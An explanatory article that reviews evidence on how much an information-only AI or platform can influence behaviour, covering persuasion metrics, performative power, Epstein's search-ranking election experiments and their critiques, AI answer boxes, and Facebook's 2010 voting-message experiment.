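# How much power an AI confined to ranking and information channels really has

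## What an information-only AI is and how its influence is measured

An information-only AI affects the world only through what people see, read or hear from it. Examples include a search engine that ranks web pages, the algorithm that orders posts on Facebook, and a chatbot that can answer questions but cannot send an email or spend money. Such a system can change things beyond the screen only when people act, for example by clicking, buying, signing or voting. Researchers can measure how often people do this and how far the system can steer what they do. These measurements also bear on boxing, a proposal in AI safety to confine a powerful AI to a narrow channel such as text.

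Information-only AI systems differ in how much of the message they control. A ranking system selects and orders items that other people made. A system that generates text also produces the items, such as an advertisement or a summary of the news. A conversational system writes for one person at a time and can answer that person's objections as they come up.

A shopping experiment comes close to comparing the two ends of this scale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent eBook readers to pick one title from a real catalog. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. When an ordinary search page moved the sponsored books up the list, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot put them first but described them neutrally, 26.8%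 did, which was not reliably different from search. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did. Participants were only choosing a book, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other choices, but it is a reason to consider ranking and conversation separately when assessing an AI's power.

Most frontier assistants in 2026 not only provide information but also run code, operate software and make purchases through tools. An estimate of an information-only AI's influence leaves out everything these tools add.

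*Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow's 2009 survey of the field evidence, describes two opposed expectations about this kind of communication. One is that controlling information comes close to controlling behavior. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that citizens are largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, because in a democracy they are expected to have opinions on matters they cannot observe for themselves. *Artificial Influence* (2023) extends this worry to AI, arguing that a system that persuades millions of people directly, without waiting for them to persuade one another, could change mass opinion quickly.

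The other expectation is that people are hard to influence. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s and found that most became more convinced of the views they started with, and very few switched parties. Political scientists called this view "minimal effects", and it dominated the field for decades. Both expectations could be right about different outcomes, since the early studies were about the choice between parties, while later experiments found that a single visit or phone call can noticeably raise turnout.

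### From exposure to action

For a message to lead to action, a person has to encounter it, pay attention to it, come to believe or want something because of it, and then act. The psychologist William McGuire proposed a model of this sort. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning framework for an American health campaign, concludes from it that a campaign loses part of its audience at every stage, so it needs very high exposure to produce a measurable effect on a population.

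A message loses part of its audience at each step between awareness and action, and these losses multiply. *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, an evaluation of an Australian campaign that promoted the arts as good for mental health, surveyed 661 people. About 24% were aware of the message. Of those, 49% understood it; of those, 97% agreed with it; and of those, 72% intended to act on it. That leaves about 8% of respondents, and they had only reported an intention to act. The 8% also overstates the campaign's effect, because 89% of all respondents agreed with the message, and most of them had never come across it.

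Exposure is often the biggest limit on an AI's influence. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. In a survey experiment that required participants to have such a conversation, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later. If the 5-point effect also held for the 73 people, the average effect across everyone who saw the advertisement would be roughly 0.04 points.

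*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An information-only AI's influence therefore depends heavily on whether it already has an audience. A chatbot that has to recruit one is limited by exposure, as any campaign is. A search engine or social feed already has an audience and decides what it sees, so it controls the factor that most limits other persuaders.

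Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers generally think the effect of one exposure to partisan media fades quickly, while the effects of repeated exposures build up. An experiment with one message could therefore overstate that message's lasting effect and understate the effect of a channel that people use every day.

The chain is also less orderly than diagrams suggest. Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, note that campaigns commonly rely on such models but that researchers have rarely tested them. A recent result suggests that people's actions can change without much change in their beliefs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for about seven minutes. In the second of two studies,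 the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petitions by only 0.15 standardized units. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one study and 0.18 across 8 in the other.

With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But an exploratory analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues offers a plausible explanation. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid volunteers, so the figure does not show how many strangers would sign after encountering the same chatbot online.

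### Experiments and units

Most of the evidence comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a ranking, message or conversation. The groups then differ, on average, only in what they received, so any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the treatment.

A survey experiment recruits people, shows them something and asks them questions, usually straight afterwards. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives. The survey version largely guarantees that people see the material and pay attention to it, which removes two of the steps at which effects shrink. Nobody knows how much to discount survey results for this. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The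 median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

Field experiments remove the need to guess, but the companies that own the large platforms control access to them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that these companies routinely run large experiments without disclosing them and only rarely let selected academics take part. *Outer Limits* (2026) explains that researchers can instead use a browser extension, which can reorder the posts in a volunteer's feed without the platform's cooperation.

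Studies report their results in several units, which are easy to confuse. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy goes from 40% to 42%, it has risen by 2 percentage points, although a headline could also call this a 5% increase.

Many outcomes, such as warmth toward a political party, have no natural unit. For these, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people normally differ on that outcome. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 and a treatment raises the average by 3, the effect is 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 56th percentile. Standard deviations do not convert into votes at a fixed rate.

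An experiment on turnout illustrates two more measures. Before a 1998 congressional election in New Haven, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to randomly chosen households. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's account, turnout was 47.2% in the group assigned to a visit and 44.8% in the group without one. The gap of 2.4 points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not anyone answered the door. The canvassers reached only 27% of the households assigned a visit. If the visits made no difference to homes that nobody reached, the effect among those reached was 2.4 divided by 0.27, or about 9 points.

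The persuasion rate goes one step further and leaves out people who would have acted anyway. It is the share of people, among those whom a message reaches and who would not otherwise have acted, who act because of it:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would act without it. In New Haven about 55% of people would not have voted unprompted, so the 9-point effect corresponds to a persuasion rate of about 16%, close to the 15.6% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow report. The same experiment can give 2.4, 9 or 16, depending on which measure is used. In a more extreme hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, mailers raise turnout by 1 point but reach only a tenth of the group, and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate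 is 50%.

A high persuasion rate can therefore go with a tiny effect on an election result. The rate also depends heavily on how many people researchers assume the message reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, derives a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the formula also has a more basic problem, which is that it often overstates the share of people whom a message causes to act.

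Many experiments end in a null result, meaning they detect no effect. How to interpret one depends on how large an effect the study could have missed. In the book experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the search page ran from 18.3% to 26.5%. Because this range includes the 20% expected by chance, Salvi and colleagues could not show that ranking had any effect. But they also could not rule out an effect of 6 points, which would be very large in a close election.

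### Performative power

All these measures describe what one particular treatment did. To ask how much power a platform has, one needs to know what it could do if it chose. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a definition:

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the set of people who use the platform, and f is an action the platform could take, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is the behavior of interest as things stand, z_f(u) is what that behavior would be under action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The formula takes the expected distance for each person, averages these distances over everyone in U, and then takes the supremum over all available actions, which is the largest value if one exists.

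Suppose a video platform has four viewers, and the behavior being measured is minutes per day spent on political videos. The platform could switch to any of three alternative rankings. The first would change viewing by an average of half a minute, and the second by an average of one minute. The third would add 6 minutes for one viewer, add 4 for another, subtract 2 for another and leave the last unchanged. These distances of 6, 4, 2 and 0 average 3, the largest average of the three rankings, so the platform's performative power over this behavior is 3 minutes a day.

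The net change in the example is only 2 minutes, because the viewer who watches less offsets part of the increase. Performative power counts the size of each change and ignores its direction, so opposite changes add up. A platform that made half its users watch more and half watch less could change everyone's behavior without changing the total, and it seems right to call that power. But an election depends on net votes, so large performative power over what people read, or even over how they vote, does not by itself mean that a platform can pick the winner.

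An experiment tests only one or a few of a platform's possible actions. The supremum is at least as large as the effect of any single action, so the measured effect is a lower bound on the platform's power, and a null result for one change to a ranking cannot show that the platform has no power. Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier study of search advertising, in which the top slot earned an advertisement 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second slot, a difference equal to 21% of the second slot's average click rate. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt later obtained lower bounds for Google and Bing in *An engine not a camera* (2024), using a browser extension that rearranges search results.

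These bounds extend from single clicks to a whole population by assuming that what one person sees does not affect what another person does. This is plausible for search but much less so for a social network. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses which users observe which others, when users partly want to act as others do. In the model, showing people more of the users who are inclined to act raises collective action, and showing them more of the reluctant users lowers it. Experiments that treat users one by one could miss this kind of influence.

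Reach matters here as much as it does in the chain of persuasion. If a ranking change shifts behavior by 3 minutes among a platform's users, who make up 40% of the population, it guarantees an average shift of only 1.2 minutes across the population. *Performative Prediction* (2023) makes the general point that neither a large market share nor a strong effect on each user is enough alone.

A platform's incentive to steer its users also depends on how much power it has. A platform that wants to predict its users accurately can learn what they already do, or steer them toward behavior that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a platform can gain from steering, compared with ordinary learning from data, is proportional to its performative power, so a platform with little power has little to gain from steering.

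Hardt and colleagues show in a model that a platform has less power when people have alternatives. People in the model adapt to an algorithm to get a favorable decision, much as video makers adjust their videos to rank higher. They will put up with the burden of adapting only up to the amount by which the service beats their best outside option. If the service is worth 10 to someone and the alternative is worth 7, the platform can impose a burden of at most 3. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, the power of each falls to zero in equilibrium. Personalization increases power, because a platform that can treat each person differently can push each one to their own limit.

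People in this model know what the algorithm requires of them and can compare it with what they would get elsewhere. Influence through information may be less visible. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of the people the chatbot steered toward sponsored titles reported noticing any bias, and people who don't notice bias have no particular reason to look for another source.

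## Reordering search results: effects on clicks and on voting preferences

A search engine does not write the pages it lists, so much of its influence comes from how it orders them. Results near the top get the most clicks, but this does not prove that position matters, because a good search engine puts the pages people want at the top. To separate the effect of position from that of relevance, researchers have to move the same page up or down and see whether its clicks change.

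### Clicks and purchases

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built a browser extension, Powermeter, to put lower bounds on the performative power of search engines. Each time a participant searched Google or Bing, the extension chose an arrangement at random and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Sometimes it left the results alone, sometimes it swapped two of the top three, and sometimes it hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. Participants otherwise searched as they normally would. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers collected data on about 57,000 searches by 85 people. Almost 99% of the clicks they analyzed were on Google.

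When Google's top result stayed in first place, people clicked on it 43% of the time. When the extension moved it down to second place, they clicked on it 24% of the time. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the relative loss as 42% in their summary and 44% in their detailed results. Moving the top result down two places reduced its click rate by 27 percentage points, well over half. Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average, but Google's original top result got more clicks in that position than the second or third result did when the extension moved one of them there.

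The losses were larger when the page also had ads and shopping boxes. On searches where Google would normally display a shopping box, the top result got 66% fewer clicks in second place on a page with ads and boxes than in first place on a page without them. Adding the ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 44% even when it stayed in first place. Only 3.2% of the recorded events came from searches of this kind, so 66% is not the loss to expect from an ordinary demotion.

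The researchers chose this combination because it resembles what Google did in the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services, often by several places, while displaying its own service in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. For a drop of two places, the Commission's decision reported a loss of clicks in the United Kingdom similar to Powermeter's. That agreement is reassuring because the researchers recruited their 85 volunteers personally or by email, and these volunteers are unlikely to be typical of search users. To protect privacy, the extension did not record what people searched for, so the results cannot show whether people click the same way when they search about politics as when they search for products.

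The case also shows a limit on this power: a search engine can move a few results without users complaining, but it cannot rearrange everything. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small for this reason, and early users gave no sign of noticing them.

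Raluca Ursu's 2018 study of the travel site Expedia used searches in which hotels appeared in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it after clicking. A low-ranked hotel therefore loses bookings mainly because fewer people look at it.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split on social media. The study showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts rotated through different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds that people would choose to read it by about 40%, although participants rarely said that position had influenced them. Position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they judged the post to be. Participants saw static images of a single page, so the result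 may not carry over to search. But if ranking works mainly by directing attention, its effect on opinions should depend on what the top pages contain and whether people read further.

### The search engine manipulation effect

In a 2015 paper, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether the order of search results can change votes. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters and named the result the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

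The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom they knew little or nothing about. They rated both candidates and said which one they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real search results on five pages, and afterward answered the same questions.

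Every participant could open the same 30 web pages, which independent raters had scored beforehand. Only the order differed between groups. One group saw the pages that most favored Gillard at the top and those that most favored Abbott at the bottom. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favored neither.

In the first experiment, 25% of the people in the biased groups showed signs of noticing the bias. Epstein and Robertson then tried to hide it. In the second experiment, they swapped the 4th and 27th results, so that the first page contained one result for the other side, and the share who showed signs of noticing fell to 15%. In the third, they swapped the 3rd and 28th results, and nobody appeared to notice. They measured awareness by asking whether anything about the results had "bothered" people, and they acknowledge that such a vague question probably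 missed some who had noticed.

The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from all 50 American states, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The fifth was the most realistic. During India's 2014 parliamentary election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters and showed them search results that favored Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These participants were in the middle of a real campaign and knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10. This experiment had no neutral control group.

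### What a 20% shift means

Epstein and Robertson summarize their findings by saying that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. That figure is easy to misread, because it refers to a measure they call vote manipulation power, or VMP. If x people in the biased groups back the candidate whom their results favor before the search, and x′ do afterward, then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

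VMP is the percentage increase in the number of people who support a candidate. If 50 out of 100 people support the candidate before the search and 60 do afterward, VMP is 10 divided by 50, or 20%, while the candidate's share of the vote has risen by 10 percentage points. If the candidate had started with only 20 supporters, gaining 10 more would give a VMP of 50%.

Epstein and Robertson published the vote counts, so it is possible to convert all five results into points:

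| Experiment | People in biased groups | Backed favored candidate before | Backed favored candidate after | VMP | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, light mask | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| American online sample | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

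The shift in the American online sample was large. After the search, 70% of the group with pro-Gillard results chose Gillard, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of the group with pro-Abbott results. Participants spent about five minutes on the search engine on average. In India, where people knew the candidates, the shift was about a fifth as large.

In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the organization AlgorithmWatch, Zweig criticizes VMP for adding together the gains of rival candidates, when any real manipulation would favor only one of them. Among the Indian participants, the favored candidate gained 4.1 points in the Gandhi group, 2.3 in the Kejriwal group and 4.2 in the Modi group. These gains add up to 10.6, which is also the VMP. The two numbers match because the favored candidate started with about a third of the votes, averaged over the three groups, so the proportional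 rise is about three times the average shift in points. Zweig concludes that biased results moved between 2% and 4% of the Indian participants, depending on the candidate.

She is right that VMP is not the share of voters who change their minds, and Epstein and Robertson describe it that way themselves when they estimate how close an election would have to be for a search engine to decide it. Their formula for a race between two candidates is

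W = i × u × VMP

Here W is the largest winning margin the search engine could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of these voters who are undecided. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of these are undecided, and VMP is 25%, so W is 2 percentage points.

Zweig rejects the formula along with the description, but the formula is correct if the undecided voters start out evenly split. Out of 1,000 voters, 80 would be online and undecided, with 40 leaning each way. A 25% rise takes the favored candidate from 40 to 50 and leaves the other with 30. The gap is 20 votes, or 2 points, even though only 10 people switched, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The weak part of the estimate is its value for VMP. With 10.6%, the figure from India, the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.85 points.

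The claim of "20% or more" also depends on how one handles the Indian data. The experiment produced a VMP of 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson then removed 56 people who had backed the favored candidate before the search and abandoned that candidate afterward, which raised VMP to 19.8%. They argue that a search engine company could identify such people and not send them biased results. But they identified these people by the outcome, and some people change their answers for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Excluding people who moved away from the favored candidate while keeping everyone who moved toward that candidate will make almost any treatment look stronger.

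Epstein often cites a second figure, 80%, which comes from moderate Republicans in the American online sample. The researchers examined many overlapping groups, and Zweig points out that anyone who does this will find some extreme values by chance. Among conservative women in India, the estimate was −11.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, repeats the misreading by describing the 2015 result as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

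Epstein attributes the size of the effect partly to trust. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn from daily use that higher results are better. Epstein reports that when his team placed the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, biased political results had less effect on participants. This suggests that position can have some effect of its own in search, unlike in the Reddit experiment. But participants also spent most of their time on the first page of results, so many probably read mainly one side, which could change their minds even without any special trust in the ranking.

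### Later experiments

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them American, using the candidates in Britain's 2015 election, David Cameron and Ed Miliband. VMP was 39.0% among participants who saw no warning, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online sample. It was 22.1% among those who saw a banner above the results naming the candidate the ranking favored, and 13.8% among those who saw both the banner and a label beside each result. The labels led people to look further down the list.

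The effect persisted even with the detailed warning and disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues compare this alternation to the equal-time rules for broadcasters.

This replication also gives mixed evidence for the 2015 paper's claim that noticing the bias makes people more susceptible to it. Among people who saw no warning, VMP was 67.9% for those who noticed the bias and 36.8% for those who did not. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as by reading more closely. Among people randomly assigned to see the warning banner, those who showed awareness of the bias shifted somewhat less than the others.

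In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) studied topics other than elections. They recruited 1,137 Americans and excluded anyone with strong beliefs about the topic. Biased results raised the number of people who took the favored side by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking, and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. In the AI experiment, the number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, a shift of 12.6 percentage points. The AI and fracking data date from March 2016, so the AI result reflects opinions from well before ChatGPT.

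All these participants searched only once, whereas a real search engine could favor one side for months. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, therefore had some people search three times, with results favoring the same candidate each time. The data come from May 2016, and the candidates were Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whom participants knew well. VMP was 14.3% after the first search, 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. If about half of the participants began on the favored side, the shift grew from roughly 7 percentage points to 11.

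Epstein, Newland and Tang describe the effects as additive, but each search added less than the one before. The second added 5.9 percentage points to VMP and the third 2.4. They also did not preregister their methods by publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. This matters because the choice of whom to exclude can change the result a great deal, as it did in India.

Few independent teams have repeated the voting experiments. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, but at least eight of them come from Epstein's own group. The 2017 study added two researchers from Northeastern University, David Lazer and Christo Wilson, but both original authors took part and the procedure was nearly the same. Studies of health searches offer some outside support. Epstein and Li describe earlier work in which people learned more about vaccines from results that linked to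 high-quality pages, though it did not measure changes of opinion. Experiments on several topics have found that undecided people lean toward whatever they read first about an unfamiliar choice, but mostly in studies by one group using one mock search engine.

### From a mock search engine to an election

The experiments probably overstate the effect in a real election, mainly because many participants knew less about the candidates than voters usually do. In the American online sample, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the Australian candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. In the two experiments with well-known candidates in a current election, India in 2014 and the United States in 2016, a single biased search produced a VMP of about 11%, a shift of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points among undecided people.

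Another difference is that participants gave their second answer as soon as they had finished searching, and nobody asked them again a week later. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be temporary, since attitude changes in a laboratory sometimes last only hours. They expect hundreds of biased searches over a campaign to make the change last. That is possible, but the only experiment on repetition stopped at three searches and had no later follow-up.

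The researchers also chose the search query. In the 2017 study it was a neutral phrase containing both candidates' names, and participants could not change it. Someone who instead searches for a candidate's name followed by "corruption" or "achievements" partly selects which results they see. Epstein and colleagues accept that supplying a neutral query may have increased participants' trust in the results and inflated the effect.

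People also choose which results to open and which other sources to use. A 2023 study led by Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, found that the news people chose to engage with was more partisan than the news Google showed them. A ranking has less influence on voters who skip the top result for a familiar outlet, or who also hear about the candidates from television, friends and social media.

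The materials were also unusually one-sided. For the 2017 study, the researchers picked the 15 pages that most strongly favored each candidate and left out everything in between, so an unmasked first page contained only strong arguments for one side. A search engine that did this to a well-known politician would have to demote the candidate's own website, encyclopedia entries and most news coverage. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds two cautions about extrapolating from India. The calculation assumes the same effect on every undecided voter, and not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates.

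Other differences, however, suggest that a determined search company could have a larger effect than the Indian experiment did, though they don't show how much larger. A company could test rankings on millions of people and keep the ones that worked, while Epstein and Robertson had only their own judgment and, halfway through the experiment, advice from a local consultant. VMP was 9.5% before they acted on that advice and 12.3% afterward, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A company could also target people who seemed undecided. And a rival candidate can answer an attack advertisement with another advertisement but has no comparable way to answer a ranking.

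### Epstein's estimates of votes shifted

Epstein's public claims go well beyond what a search engine could do under favorable conditions. In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, Epstein (2016) wrote that Google "has already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. In another version of the article, for ProMarket, he wrote that it has "likely" been doing so. According to the 2015 paper, nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%, and biased rankings "could conceivably" affect many of them. That figure measures how many elections are close and is not evidence that Google decided any of them.

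In his 2023 testimony, Epstein told senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016 and that, without a system to monitor it, Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. About 155 million people voted in that election. If 8% of them were both online and undecided, as in the 2015 paper's example, that would be about 12.4 million people, less than half of Epstein's upper figure. To reach that figure, Google would have to change all of their votes and as many again among people who had already decided. The comparison is not exact, because Epstein also has in mind search suggestions, YouTube recommendations and reminders to vote, but the ranking experiments cannot support a total that depends on those other methods.

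Calculating how many votes Google has shifted requires knowing how far the results voters saw favored a candidate and how much such results change real votes. The experiments give a laboratory estimate of the second. To measure the first, Epstein's group has recruited a politically balanced panel of American voters, more than 16,000 of them by March 2025, whose computers send the group what Google and other platforms show them. Epstein says this content shows extreme political bias. But nobody can calculate the number of shifted votes yet, because Epstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they could not yet measure exactly how much similarly biased content voters see.

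Biased results would also not prove that anyone intended the bias. The 2015 paper notes that an algorithm that rewards popular pages could push one candidate to the top without any decision by an employee. The effect on voters would be the same, but a claim that a company rigged an election requires evidence about what the company did.

Epstein and his colleagues answer some of their critics in the 2025 paper. They note that an article disputing VMP as a measure has not been peer reviewed, nor have others that deny that search results are biased or argue that other influences would outweigh them. They also argue that their experiments may have underestimated the real effect, because voters could see biased results dozens or hundreds of times. The first reply does not address the arithmetic, which anyone can check against the published vote counts. The second is a fair point about single searches,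 but it does not settle whether the effect lasts or holds up against competing sources.

A search engine that heavily favored one side could probably sway a few percent of the undecided voters who look up the candidates, and considerably more in a contest where people know little about the options, such as a local race or an obscure referendum.

### One answer instead of a list

People can still scroll down ranked results and read the other side, but search engines increasingly make this unnecessary by writing an answer at the top of the page. Many people stopped there even before chatbots became common. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 43.9% of searches ended without a click in 2016 and 64.8% in 2020.

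In their own experiments, Epstein, Lee and colleagues again used the Australian candidates of 2010. Above a balanced list of results, which alternated between pages for Gillard and pages for Abbott, they placed a box with a statement that one of the two was "the better candidate" and a supporting quote of a line or two. VMP was 38.6%, about as large as the effect of a fully biased ranking. When the results were biased, adding a box with the same bias raised VMP only from 44.1% to 48.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people clicked on about a fifth fewer results.

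The answer box seems to have changed votes without changing what participants thought of the candidates. Their ratings of how much they liked and trusted the two candidates did not shift significantly in favor of the one the box recommended. People who must choose between two foreign politicians they have no view about may simply take a recommendation. This influence could matter for offices that voters know little about, but the result is weaker evidence that an answer box could overcome an existing preference.

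In the next experiment, participants chose questions from a menu and heard spoken answers from an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, instead of seeing a list of results. The candidates came from Australia's 2019 election, and participants' average rating of their familiarity with them was barely above the minimum. One biased answer produced a VMP of 43.8%, and six produced 65.8%. When the second of the six answers favored the other candidate, to disguise the bias, VMP was 50.0%. In the 2025 study of repeated exposure, Epstein and colleagues used the same assistant and let people ask two questions in each of three rounds. VMP rose from 72.1% to 91.2% and then to 98.6%. If half of the participants favored the promoted candidate at the start, a VMP of 98.6% means that almost all of them did by the end.

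The assistant could invent facts, which a system that only ranks pages cannot do. In the ranking experiments, the pages were real and everyone had access to both sides. The assistant gave nearly the same answer in both groups but swapped the names, so the candidate it favored always wanted closer ties with the United States and the other always wanted more trade with Russia and China. The assistant experiments therefore measure what happens when people know nothing about a choice, get invented facts about it from a single source, and have no other source to consult. Any system that writes its own answers could invent facts this way, but users who check even one claim elsewhere could discover the deception.

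Modern AI search falls between these cases, since it usually writes an answer and lets the user ask for more. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a preregistered experiment posted in August 2026, tested AI search on the topic of ranked-choice voting, a system many people know little about, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI returned information for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or sycophantic (flattering the user). The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect.

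In the same experiment, people who believed that machines are generally more accurate or objective than humans were more susceptible to the slanted information, as Epstein's account would predict, but people who already trusted AI were less susceptible. Those who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both the slant and the flattery, much as voters in the search experiments changed their preferences less when they already knew the candidates.

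## Facebook's experiments on votes, moods and political attitudes, 2010 to 2020

The search experiments used a mock search engine and then asked people how they would vote. Facebook has experimented on people using its own site as usual, and in two elections researchers checked public records to see who had voted. Those two experiments suggest that an election-day message brought hundreds of thousands of extra people to the polls each time. Experiments during the 2020 election changed people's feeds for much longer and found almost no change in their political attitudes. The 2020 studies were too small to detect a change in turnout as small as the one in 2010, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

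### The election-day message of 2010

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook placed a message at the top of the News Feed, its main stream of posts, for almost every adult American who visited the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes three randomly assigned groups. The largest, of about 60 million people, saw a "social message" that encouraged them to vote, with a link to information about polling places, a count of users who had reported voting, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. A second group of 611,044 saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

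The pictures raised the share of people who clicked the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. Friends could see the click, though, so some people may have clicked just to look like voters. Bond and colleagues therefore matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than in the control group. The message without pictures made no measurable difference to turnout.

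Even with 61 million participants, these estimates are fairly imprecise, because the smallest group limits the precision of a comparison and only about 1% of users were in the control group. That is roughly 63,000 people with matched records, if matching worked equally well in every group. The 95% confidence interval for the social message runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. For the message without pictures, it extends more than half a point in either direction, so that null result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the social message's. Comparing the two messages directly gives better evidence that the pictures mattered, and that difference was also 0.39 points.

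Canvassers in New Haven raised turnout by 2.4 points in the households assigned a visit, about six times Facebook's effect. But they had to go from door to door, while Facebook reached 60 million people in a day.

### From 0.39 points to 340,000 votes

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message led about 60,000 people to vote directly. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, explain the method in their report on a repeat of the experiment in 2012. They multiply the effect by the number of people who got the message and whose voting records the researchers could match. The records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so they then divide by 0.40 to estimate the effect nationwide. For 2010, when about 6.2 million of the matched users saw the social message, the calculation is

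0.0039 × 6,200,000 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000

This assumes that the message worked equally well in the other states. It also assumes that the message had no effect on users the researchers could not match, for example because they used a nickname on Facebook, so the true number may be higher.

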